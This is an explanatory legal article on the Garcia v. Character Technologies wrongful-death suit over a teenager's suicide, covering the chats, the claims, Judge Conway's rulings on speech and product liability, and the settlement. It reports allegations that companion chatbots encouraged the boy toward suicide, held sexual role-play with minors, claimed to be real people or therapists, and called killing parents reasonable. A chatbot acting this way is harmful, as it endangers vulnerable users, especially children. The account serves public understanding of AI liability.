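# Garcia v. Character Technologies: the chatbot wrongful-death suit and its settlement

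## Sewell Setzer's death and the families' lawsuits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a federal lawsuit in Florida over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters, for the previous ten months. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) called it the first suit in a US federal court to accuse an AI firm of causing a user's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, with final terms and court approvals still to come. The case ended in October 2026 with a dismissal with prejudice, which bars Garcia from bringing the same claims again.

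No jury heard the evidence. The public record consists of court filings, chat logs, Setzer's journal, parts of a police report and press interviews. Much of it became public through Garcia and her lawyers.

### The app in 2023 and 2024

Character Technologies, Inc., the company behind the app, is also commonly called Character.AI. It led the market in companion chatbots, which are built to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship with the user. When the columnist Kevin Roose wrote about the case for The New York Times in October 2024, more than 20 million people used the service. The company said they spent an average of more than an hour a day on it.

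Anyone could make a character by typing in a name, a tagline, a short description, an opening greeting and, optionally, a longer "definition", usually sample dialogue. After the greeting, everything the character said was written by a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces replies by predicting the next words. The user's instructions influenced the replies, but the model did not always follow them. The *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), the document that opened Garcia's lawsuit, contains allegations, not proven facts. It alleges that a tester for Garcia's lawyers made a character with the instruction that she would never agree to tell a story, asked her for one, and got it immediately.

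That test had a legal purpose because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The character in the case imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and the company told Roose that a user had created it without the rights holders' permission. Garcia's lawyers therefore needed to show that the words Setzer read came from the company's model and not from that user.

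The app had few safeguards for children. It had no parental controls or separate settings for minors, and its terms of service set a minimum age of 13 in the United States. According to the complaint, Apple's App Store rated the app 12+ until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. The lawyers inferred the date partly from one-star reviews by children who had lost access. Small text in each chat reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. By October 2024 the company had added a pop-up that directed some users to a suicide prevention hotline when their messages contained certain keywords, but Roose reported that the pop-up was not active in February, when Setzer died.

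### From April 2023 to February 2024

Setzer began using the app in April 2023, shortly after his 14th birthday. The complaint gives the date as 14 April "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Surviving logs show that he tried many characters, that several chats turned into sexual role-play, and that he mentioned his age in some of them. Over the summer he settled on Daenerys, whom he called Dany. Barron found that he was soon writing to her almost daily.

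People around him noticed a change but did not know the cause. His mother alleges that by May or June he had become withdrawn, and he quit the school basketball team. On 31 August he received his first demerit, for falling asleep in class, a day after a very long session recorded in the chat logs. Barron counted two more demerits in September and seven in October. Late in the year he started paying the app's $9.99 monthly fee with a debit card his parents had given him for snacks.

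Setzer's parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. His mother said he had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child but had no serious mental health problems before this. According to the complaint, the therapist did not know about Character.AI and advised less time on social media.

On 23 February 2024 Setzer got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, and his parents took his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that day that he could not stop thinking about Dany. On 28 February he found the phone and opened the app. In the last messages published so far, he told the character that he loved her and could come home to her right away, and the chatbot urged him to do so. He died that evening. The police found the conversation when they opened his phone,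 and a detective told Garcia about it the next day.

The dates, the journal and the messages are fairly well documented, but the claim that the app caused Setzer's decline is an allegation. The complaint supports it with how quickly his mental health worsened after he started using the app, his therapist's view that he had some kind of addiction, and the chats themselves. The therapist's view is the weakest evidence, since the therapist had never heard of the app and could hardly have identified it as the cause.

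The sources also disagree on whether Setzer thought Dany was real. Garcia's lawyers wrote that he lacked the maturity to understand that she was not. Roose wrote that he knew he was talking to a language model. Both may be right. He once told his mother that he was only texting an AI bot, yet in his last days he wrote in his journal that the world of *Game of Thrones* was real and that he belonged there.

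### The complaint of October 2024

Garcia's lawyers came from the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that had already sued Meta, TikTok and Snap. They filed the suit in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando, on 22 October 2024. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The suit named Google because it had employed the founders before they started the company and had rehired them in August 2024.

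Most of the claims rest on two legal ideas. Strict product liability is liability for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. The defect can lie in the warnings or in the design; a design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned the product, as opposed to a fault in one copy of it. Negligence does require carelessness: a failure to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owes a duty of care, causing harm. The complaint makes eleven claims:

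1. Strict liability, failure to warn (all defendants): they knew the app was dangerous for minors and did not tell the public.
2. Strict liability, defective design (Character.AI and Google): the app lacked guardrails that a reasonable alternative design would have had.
3. Negligence per se (Character.AI): the company broke laws against the sexual solicitation of minors, which counts as negligence in itself.
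4. Negligence, failure to warn (Character.AI): a careful company would have warned users and parents.
5. Negligence, defective design (Character.AI): a careful company would have built a safer app.
6. Intentional infliction of emotional distress (all defendants): aiming the app at children without safeguards was outrageous conduct.
7. Wrongful death (all defendants): the acts above caused Setzer's death.
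8. Survivor action (all defendants): damages for the same acts, on the footing that the right to sue outlives the victim.
9. Unjust enrichment (all defendants): they profited from his subscription fees and personal data.
10. Deceptive and unfair trade practices under Florida law (all defendants): characters passed themselves off as real people and as qualified therapists.
11. Loss of consortium (all defendants): Garcia lost her child's companionship.

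Garcia asked for compensation and punitive damages. She also wanted court orders requiring warnings to parents, filters for harmful content and limits on training models with children's data. Her most drastic request was for "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of models that the company had built with improperly obtained data.

In January 2025, Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that chatbot output is protected speech. A judge deciding such a motion hears no testimony. She assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Judge Conway denied most of the motion in May 2025 but made no finding about why Setzer died. The case could then proceed to discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

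### The company's reply and what the chats show

The company said in a statement carried by TechCentral, "We are heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users." Its head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, told Roose that its rules prohibited "the promotion or depiction of self-harm and suicide". The company promised a notice after an hour on the app, a blunter warning that the chatbot is not a person, and a longer list of terms that would bring up the hotline message for minors. In a statement to the podcast Machines Like Us for *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?*, it said it had since launched a separate model for teenagers with more conservative limits on its replies, and declined to comment on pending litigation.

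Character.AI's app let users rewrite a chatbot's reply, and an "edited" label then appeared beside it. After reviewing Setzer's account, the company told Roose that some of the more sexual and graphic replies had been edited, presumably by Setzer himself. This weakens any argument that relies on the wording of an edited message. But Roose found that most of the messages Setzer received had not been edited, and he had similar conversations with the app on his own account. Garcia's lawyers had disclosed the labels in the complaint, adding that they could not tell whether the original replies were milder or worse.

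The published chats contain much that helps the company. In September 2023, Setzer told a therapist-style character that he might kill himself. The character asked him not to and suggested he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. He answered that it did not understand. When he raised the subject with Dany that winter, the replies in the passage Roose published included "I won't let you hurt yourself".

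According to the complaint, the Dany character kept returning to suicide after Setzer had brought it up, and asked whether he had a plan. When he said he was unsure it would work, the chatbot replied that this was no reason not to go through with it.

Barron, who published many of the chats for the first time, attributes most of this to how heavily an LLM's replies depend on the exact words it receives. When Setzer wrote "kill" or "suicide", the character usually tried to dissuade him. When he wrote about getting to her or seeing her soon, the model continued the love story and encouraged him. Former Google employees told Barron that an earlier chatbot had also handled explicit statements easily but had difficulty with euphemisms.

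If that is right, the company's new pop-up addresses only part of the problem. A keyword trigger would probably have caught the September conversation and the ones that winter, and hotline information from outside the story might have had more effect than a suggestion from a character in it. The trigger would probably have missed the last published exchange, which contains no obvious keyword.

Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her son made other statements, which the public has not seen, in the minutes before his death (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She said her lawyers had read them and cited them in court filings, but she had not been allowed to read them because the company claimed the messages as confidential trade secrets.

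### Roose's article and the Hard Fork episode

Most people first heard of the case through *Can a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide*, which Roose published in The New York Times the week the suit was filed. He had interviewed Garcia and read a draft of the complaint, some of the chat logs and parts of the journal. The article also gave the company's answers and context that a plaintiff's lawyer has no reason to include. Roose had talked to people who spoke well of their AI companions, and he had mostly enjoyed trying them himself. He quoted Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher, who did not think AI companionship was inherently dangerous but saw evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users, and for people going through change, as teenagers often are.

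Roose wrote that adolescent mental health problems "rarely stem from a single cause" and that Setzer's experience might not be typical. In Hard Fork's *The Elon-ction + Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024), an episode of the podcast he hosts with Casey Newton, he said Setzer was really struggling and might have struggled even without Character.AI. But he faulted the app because the character almost never stepped out of the story, which made it harder for Setzer to get help that could have made a difference.

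His guest, the journalist Laurie Segall, was more confident, and thought the outcome would have been much different if Setzer had never come across the app. Newton said that he could not explain anyone's suicide from the outside, but that the reporting showed major safety failures. He also raised access to lethal means at home, a factor separate from chatbots that research links to a higher risk of adolescent suicide. Roose's position seems the best supported of the three. Segall's depends on what would have happened without the app, which the chats cannot show.

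The episode included a clip from Segall's interview in which Garcia recalled asking her son whom he was texting and feeling relieved when he said it was an AI bot and not a person. Her account matters for the failure-to-warn claims, which depend on the idea that a warned parent would have stepped in. The hosts also replayed an interview with the chief executive of Nomi, a rival app, who argued that users in distress do not want a scripted message and that the bot should recommend a helpline only if it decides to do so in character. At least one company in this market evidently kept its bot in character by design.

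Roose's article also included critics of the campaign against the companies. Some thought the alarm was overblown and the evidence thin. Others dismissed the campaign as a "lawyer-led cash grab", or thought it too simple to hold technology responsible for every mental health problem young people have. After the article came out, people wrote to ask Roose what he would have said if fantasy books had drawn Setzer out of reality instead. He replied on the podcast that one could debate such counterfactuals all day. The comparison overlooks that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can respond when a user says he wants to die.

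The story's origins may also raise concerns. Segall had brought the case to Roose, who told his readers that he interviewed Garcia during a media tour timed to the lawsuit. The chats that Barron published a year later gave a more mixed picture. Roose had said on the podcast that the Dany character never directed Setzer to mental health resources, but Barron found that another character on the app had.

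### The other four families

The January 2026 settlement also covered four suits by other families.

The first came from Texas on 9 December 2024, through the same lawyers. In the *Complaint for Strict Liability* (2024), two mothers sued on behalf of a 17-year-old boy, J.F., and an 11-year-old girl, B.R. The app's chatbots allegedly encouraged J.F., who is autistic, to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. B.R.'s mother alleged that the app had manipulated and abused her daughter. The families wanted the app taken offline until the defendants could show that it was safe, a remedy Garcia had not requested. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google responded that it was a separate company from Character.AI. The court reportedly sent the case to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial, although both mothers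 had disavowed any user agreement their children might have accepted.

Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Colorado in September 2025 over the death of their daughter Juliana, who died by suicide in November 2023 at age 13. They alleged that chatbots had drawn her into sexual conversations and distanced her from her family, and that when she told one of them about her suicidal thoughts, the app did not direct her to help or alert anyone.

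A second Colorado family, suing under initials, brought a case for a daughter who survived. The family mainly alleged that the app's characters had exposed her to sexual abuse through explicit chats.

The New York suit concerned a girl identified in the filings as Nina. Her family alleged that chatbots manipulated her emotionally and engaged her in sexual role-play, and that she attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app.

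## Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech from the government. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages over someone's words uses government power against the speaker. In their motions to dismiss, the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, whatever the facts of Setzer's death.

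### The company's argument

Character.AI could cite decades of failed lawsuits over songs, broadcasts and games. Its lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, wrote that "the medium makes no difference." According to Courthouse News, the company's motion cited suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

The free-speech group FIRE (2025), which later backed the company's request for an appeal, listed other cases. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold a television network responsible after a boy allegedly became addicted to violent programmes and copied them. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Company* (1981), a California court expected liability to make networks timid about controversial material. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a case about a Tupac Shakur recording, a Texas federal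 court predicted that record companies would sell only the blandest music if they were held liable.

The judges in these cases worried mainly that a network with a duty to its most vulnerable viewer would have to change the programme for everyone. That worry applies only partly to chatbots, because an LLM writes each reply for one user. Character.AI could in principle have changed what it sent to a 14-year-old who talked about suicide without changing what it sent to adults.

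The company's other argument was that the app's users, as listeners, have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". It made this argument in its reply brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. It also quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of speech, not speakers. On this view, nobody has to determine who wrote a chatbot's message.

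The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, saw why this approach might appeal to the defendants. A company that avoids calling itself the publisher of its chatbot's words can still deny being the publisher when someone sues it for defamation. But he thought the approach gave up some of the defendants' best arguments, and he was uncomfortable celebrating the right to receive messages when the recipient was allegedly addicted to them and used them for self-harm.

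The lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

### Garcia's answer

Garcia replied that the First Amendment does not protect a chatbot's predicted text because it is not speech. Even if it were, she argued, the protection would not extend to harmful output of the kind that led to her son's death. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) summarised both arguments. She also denied that the company could assert its users' rights.

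A University of Colorado law clinic developed the first point in a friend-of-the-court brief for three youth groups that were not parties to the case (Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance). Neven Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* explains the clinic's argument that an LLM produces text by applying statistical methods to its training data, so the text has no human intent or expressive purpose behind it. Copyright law already denies protection to material that no human created, and the clinic wanted the same rule to apply under the First Amendment. It also argued that the court should not decide the question on a motion to dismiss, because it first needed facts about the technology.

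The copyright comparison is the weakest of these. Copyright rewards authors, but the First Amendment also protects readers, so the government could not ban the *Odyssey* even though nobody holds its copyright.

Garcia's fallback argument received less attention, though part of it looks strong. She told the Senate subcommittee that an adult who had sent her son the same sexual messages would be in prison. Courts uphold laws against soliciting minors, even though those laws restrict words. Her argument about the messages on suicide is harder to defend, because the cases on songs and broadcasts favour the defendants.

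### Which claims and defendants survived

Conway heard argument on 28 April 2025. She signed her ruling, *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), on 20 May, and the court released it the next day.

The judge permanently dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct in this case took place entirely on a screen. In any event, the conduct targeted Setzer, and his mother was not present to witness it.

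All the other claims went forward, some of them narrowly. Conway let the negligence per se claim stand because neither side had offered more than bare assertions on whether a text chat can be simulated sexual activity under Florida's child-exploitation law. For the unfair-trade claim, it was enough that Garcia had alleged Setzer believed characters were real, although she had not alleged that he took the therapist characters for licensed professionals. On unjust enrichment, Conway was not ready to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for Setzer's personal data.

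Alphabet left the case because Garcia asked at the hearing to release it. Character Technologies and Google remained defendants after Conway accepted, for the time being, that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design, and that Google could be liable for its part in the app. The two founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway denied their motions but allowed them to try again after 90 days, during which Garcia could collect evidence on that question.

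### How Conway handled the speech defence

Conway first ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. People in court normally cannot rely on someone else's rights, but the Supreme Court has been lenient with suppliers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), it let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that barred sales of weak beer to young men but not to young women. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), it let a lecturer convicted of giving contraceptives to an unmarried student rely on the rights of unmarried people. Conway treated the company like the vendor and the lecturer because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could distribute.

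The company still had to show that what its users received was speech. It quoted an appeals court's statement that "speech is speech" and called its chatbot's output pure speech, but Judge Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

The defendants had relied mostly on two analogies. They said that talking to a character on the app is like talking to a computer-controlled character in a video game or to another person on social media, and that the Supreme Court has protected both media. Conway answered that they had to explain *how* the app resembled those media, not just that it did. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media sites moderate posts,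 it treated a company's selection of other people's posts as expressive in itself. The defendants had not shown which of these reasons applied to an LLM.

Garcia wanted the court to require an intent to express something. Conway agreed with the defendants that this requirement belongs to the test for expressive conduct, which courts use when somebody acts without words, for instance by burning a flag. But she reasoned that, since the test determines whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, speech itself must be expressive. She therefore had to decide whether the chatbot's output was expressive.

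This is the weakest step in the ruling. Courts ask whether conduct such as flag burning expresses anything because it might not. They do not usually ask this about sentences, and Conway herself quoted a judge who wrote that pure speech has never needed a particular message.

Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* to decide whether the output was expressive. Barrett contrasted two ways of moderating a site. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. If the company tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and an LLM works out what that means, it is less clear that a human being with First Amendment rights has chosen to exclude any message. Barrett left that question open. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case "at this stage", and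 said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

### What "not prepared to hold" means

Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds at this early stage, but she did not hold that the chatbot's output was unprotected. In support, she cited another Florida ruling, in which a judge had declined to dismiss claims in a case's "infancy" while the law was unsettled. The company could have raised the defence again at summary judgment, when a judge decides on the evidence whether a case needs a trial. Because Conway is a trial judge, her ruling also does not bind other courts.

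Some news reports misstated the ruling. Maruccia wrote in TechSpot (*Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected*) that a federal judge had ruled that the chatbot lacks First Amendment protections. Courthouse News reported that the judge said the company's language models are not speech. The Associated Press reported the ruling correctly, with both qualifiers.

The dispute was over the rights of the people who make and use the chatbot. Conway may have added to the confusion by writing in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. That is true, but nobody had claimed otherwise, and Goldman called the footnote a strawman.

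### Critics of the order and the replies to them

FIRE mainly objected that arranging words into intelligible messages is speech, whatever tool is used. It compared Setzer's chats to interactive *Game of Thrones* fan fiction, or to a conversation with an actor dressed as one of the characters, and expected a court to protect both. Goldman called the suggestion that there was no speech here "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". He thought a court could reasonably ask only who the speaker was.

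Garcia's side can reply that FIRE's comparisons all include a person who composes the words, such as the fan who writes a story or the actor who improvises lines. Nobody at Character.AI wrote the chatbot's messages to Setzer or read them before they reached him, so the comparisons assume that the chatbot's output is speech, which is the point in dispute.

The same difficulty affects *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a precedent that FIRE cited against the order and that Goldman criticised Conway for not discussing. In that case, decided a month before her order, a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the online game Roblox had addicted its players. But that judge relied on the fact that the games' algorithms generated words and images their human creators intended. The parties in Orlando disagreed about whether that is true of an LLM.

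FIRE's argument about Barrett was stronger. No other justice joined her opinion, which addressed facts that were not before the Court and said only that the implications "might" differ. It offers little support for finding that chatbot output is not speech, though it is a more reasonable basis for waiting to decide.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) addressed the question of intent in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which traced the human choices involved in making a chatbot. Developers choose the training data, and workers label it. Many companies write rules for what the model should and should not say. Reviewers then score draft answers against the company's criteria, and this reinforcement training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Finally, someone writes a system prompt, a set of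 standing instructions.

EFF and CDT's clearest example was the social media company X, whose chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions because programmers had instructed it to. They also argued that speakers need not control every word. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, could not predict all its replies because it built many of them from what the user typed.

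Users contribute to a chatbot's output too. Someone who asks for a poem about trees is using the chatbot as a tool to express themselves. Users may also direct a chatbot without noticing. As an example, EFF and CDT cited a journalist whose prompts had led Microsoft's chatbot to play a machine with forbidden desires. The journalist, Kevin Roose, later broke the story of Setzer's death.

The brief makes it hard to deny that LLM output can carry human expression. A refusal that a company scripted does, and so does a message promoting a view its programmers chose. The brief is less convincing about the messages that mattered most in this case. Character.AI's rules prohibited promoting suicide, so a reply that encouraged Setzer to kill himself went against the choices the company says it made. Calling that reply the company's expression would mean accepting that people can express what they tried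 to forbid. The alternative is to treat the reply as Setzer's own expression because his prompts drew it out. That is plausible for the replies he may have edited, but it would also make a boy the author of unedited messages that allegedly harmed him.

Others were more concerned with the consequences. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called it unfortunate that Conway might find that chatbot output is not speech. Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argued that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what an AI may tell people. FIRE asked whether officials could forbid AI systems to criticise them, or order the systems to omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from their answers.

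This is a good reason not to place all chatbot output outside the First Amendment, but it does not mean Garcia's suit had to fail. EFF itself wrote that the law can still regulate chatbots and address the harm they cause, if the rules fit the harm. FIRE pointed out that people already sue AI companies for defamation, which makes no sense unless the output is speech. But the First Amendment does not protect defamation, so the example also shows that a company can lose such a case even when its chatbot's output counts as speech.

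Garcia's lawyers preferred to focus on product defects rather than speech. Meetali Jain, the founder of the Tech Justice Law Project, said in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology that the ruling let a grieving mother hold companies accountable for marketing a defective product. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project praised Conway for reaching what it regarded as the core issue, whether the LLM was defective.

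### A speaker or only a listener

Underneath these arguments is a disagreement about whether speech needs a human being who means it, or only someone to receive it.

The best precedent for the argument from listeners' rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which concerned Americans' right to receive propaganda from abroad. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Court did not have to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send it. EFF and CDT concluded that protection does not depend on the speaker's rights. *Lamont* supports that conclusion, but the propaganda still came from people with a message, so the case leaves open whether there has to be a speaker at all.

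The argument for requiring a human speaker appears in the order's account of Google's internal worries. Google employees had feared that users would read too much into an LLM's text, because people are used to language that comes from somebody "who [has] accountability for what is said". Their concern drew on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. If that is right, a reader's sense of receiving a message is partly mistaken and a poor basis for a constitutional right.

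Conway did not choose between the two views. She let the company rely on the rights of listeners, but then asked whether the output reflected a human being's expressive choice, which is a question about speakers. She was right to wait for evidence if speech needs a speaker, because only evidence about the training and the instructions could show how far anyone at the company had chosen what the characters said. If listeners are enough, she had little reason to wait, since the words are the same however the company produced them.

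Both sides also had reasons to be vague about who was speaking. FIRE noted that Garcia's amended complaint described the output as the defendants' own words, spoken to Setzer through their product. That description helps to prove the defendants' responsibility but undermines her claim that no one was speaking. The more the company showed that it had shaped the replies, to claim them as its own speech, the more responsible it would look for them.

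### The attempt at an immediate appeal

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait until the case ends before appealing. A federal judge can make an exception for a debatable and controlling question of law if an early answer might end the case sooner. Character Technologies asked Conway for this exception in June 2025. Google made its own request, with support from two technology industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025).

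FIRE, EFF and CDT wrote their briefs for this stage, so Conway had not seen their criticisms when she ruled in May. FIRE urged her to let a higher court rule early because later courts tend to follow the first rulings on a new technology. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first appeals court decision on Section 230. Hundreds of courts later adopted that decision's broad reading of the law.

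Conway refused outside groups permission to file any of their four briefs, saying in a short docket entry that the briefs would not help her decide whether to allow an appeal (Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025)). Garcia opposed the appeal. Her side conceded that the speech questions might be important and influential but said that answering them would do little to move the case along (Mealey's *Family* (2025)).

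By 15 July Conway had denied both companies' requests for an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the court could not review her ruling without analysing Garcia's factual allegations. She evidently did not accept the defendants' argument that the First Amendment disposed of every claim, or FIRE's argument that the issue was a question of pure law.

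### The same question in later cases

The settlement ended *Garcia* without resolving the question, which other litigants have taken up. In autumn 2026 a widow was suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which killed her husband. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Any appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, where Character.AI had wanted to take the question in 2025.

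## Is the app a defective product, and can Google be liable?

Garcia's strict liability claims could have failed even without a First Amendment defence, because strict liability covers only products. Someone hurt by a service, such as a bad repair, has to prove carelessness. Courts have mostly refused to apply strict liability to ideas.

### Product or service

The defendants called the app a service. Lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) trace this argument to the prevailing theory that software is not a product. Older cases about violent entertainment also supported the defendants. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), an appeals court distinguished the physical container from what it communicates.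 On that reasoning, a cassette would be a defective product if it caught fire, but not if the film on it inspired a killing.

Garcia replied that the defendants were treating the question as all or nothing. She argued that the app might have some features of a service but also had many features of a product. Character.AI marketed it across the country and offered it through app stores. She alleged in the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* that a safer design was technically feasible at little or no extra production cost. In briefs that Law360 reported on, she described the missing age checks and filters as design defects, not speech.

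Florida law gave Conway little guidance on whether an app is a product. The state's Supreme Court had adopted strict liability in 1976 from a legal text that gives examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Courts elsewhere disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One California judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while another let claims proceed over particular platform functions.

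In the May 2025 order, Conway relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it conveyed. Conway also cited a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, which had chosen not to use age detection tools. No judge adopted that recommendation, because the parties ended the case first. This is weak authority, though it was probably enough at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

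Conway held that Character.AI's app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

### Where the line falls

The app's failure to confirm its users' ages is on the product side. It can be identified without reading any chats, and an age check would work the same way whatever the characters discussed.

It is harder to show that the missing age check caused harm. Setzer was 14 and the app's terms allowed users from 13, so even a perfect check would have let him in. It could have helped him only if Character.AI had treated users it knew were 14 differently, such as by giving them a more restricted model. Garcia therefore needed to combine this defect with others.

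The last published message from the Daenerys character urged Setzer to come home to her. A claim that these words were dangerous concerns expression, so it falls outside product liability under the line Conway drew. But Garcia could instead claim that the app had no mechanism for spotting a child in crisis. The defect would then be the missing safeguard, and the message would be part of how that defect caused harm.

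Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Read broadly, that sentence would erase the distinction between design and content, since almost any harmful reply is possible only because the designer did not prevent it. She also treated the app's lack of a way to exclude indecent content as a design choice, although nobody can judge such a filter without looking at the content it lets through.

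Human-like design is harder to classify than either example. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* calls it the app's most prominent design feature, but Garcia's allegations about it cover several different things. An ellipsis appeared while a character was supposedly typing, which is plainly part of the interface. Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", which is a matter of style but also part of a reply's wording. Many characters insisted, when asked, that they were real people, which is a statement with a meaning.

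Conway treated human mannerisms as part of the app's design without distinguishing among them. The argument for this is that the company could make its characters sound less human across the whole app without targeting any particular message. The argument against it is that a character's voice is part of what a writer expresses, and role-play consists of pretending to be a person. The claim that the typing dots were a design defect would probably have survived. The characters' statements that they were human seem to fit better under Garcia's unfair-trade claim, which is about deception.

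### Goldman's and Bambauer's objections

Goldman would have held that intangible things are never products, because product liability applies only to movable physical goods (chattels). That rule is clear, but Florida's courts had not adopted it. Even the newer legal definition that Conway quoted in a footnote, which starts from physical goods, includes electricity when people distribute and use it much as they do physical goods.

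He also called the line between the app and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a strong objection to the content filter but a weaker one to the Lyft case, where the plaintiff complained that the app had distracted a driver, not that it had persuaded him of anything.

Goldman's third objection was that app design is expression. He wrote that the First Amendment prohibited the government from requiring age checks online, so an app without them could not be defective. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). It isn't clear that a general chat app is the same kind of site, but the prohibition is no longer as absolute as Goldman described it.

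By contrast, *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, by Jane Bambauer, a University of Florida professor who teaches free speech and tort law, attacked the speech ruling but endorsed the product analysis. By limiting the product claims to things like age checks and user controls, Conway had avoided the First Amendment defences that media companies usually raise. But Bambauer noticed that Conway called the chatbot's output "expressions" after declining to hold that it was speech. Conway's defenders can answer that courts keep ideas out of product liability for reasons of tort law, whether or not the First Amendment protects them, but the wording still fits poorly with her earlier doubts.

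Legal guides treat the order as part of a trend. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says it extends the approach of the social media cases to chatbots. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, a slide deck from July 2026, gives as its first point from *Garcia* that the app "may be considered" a product. That wording is fair because the ruling only tested the complaint.

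### What Garcia still had to prove

Garcia's negligence claims required a duty of care. Florida law does not generally make one person responsible for another's suicide. The main exception covers those who take custody of someone, such as a hospital with a confined patient. Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of Setzer but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway found that she had cited no authority for this.

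Conway found a duty on another basis. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must reduce it or take precautions. She accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that the defendants knew of the app's risks and could control them.

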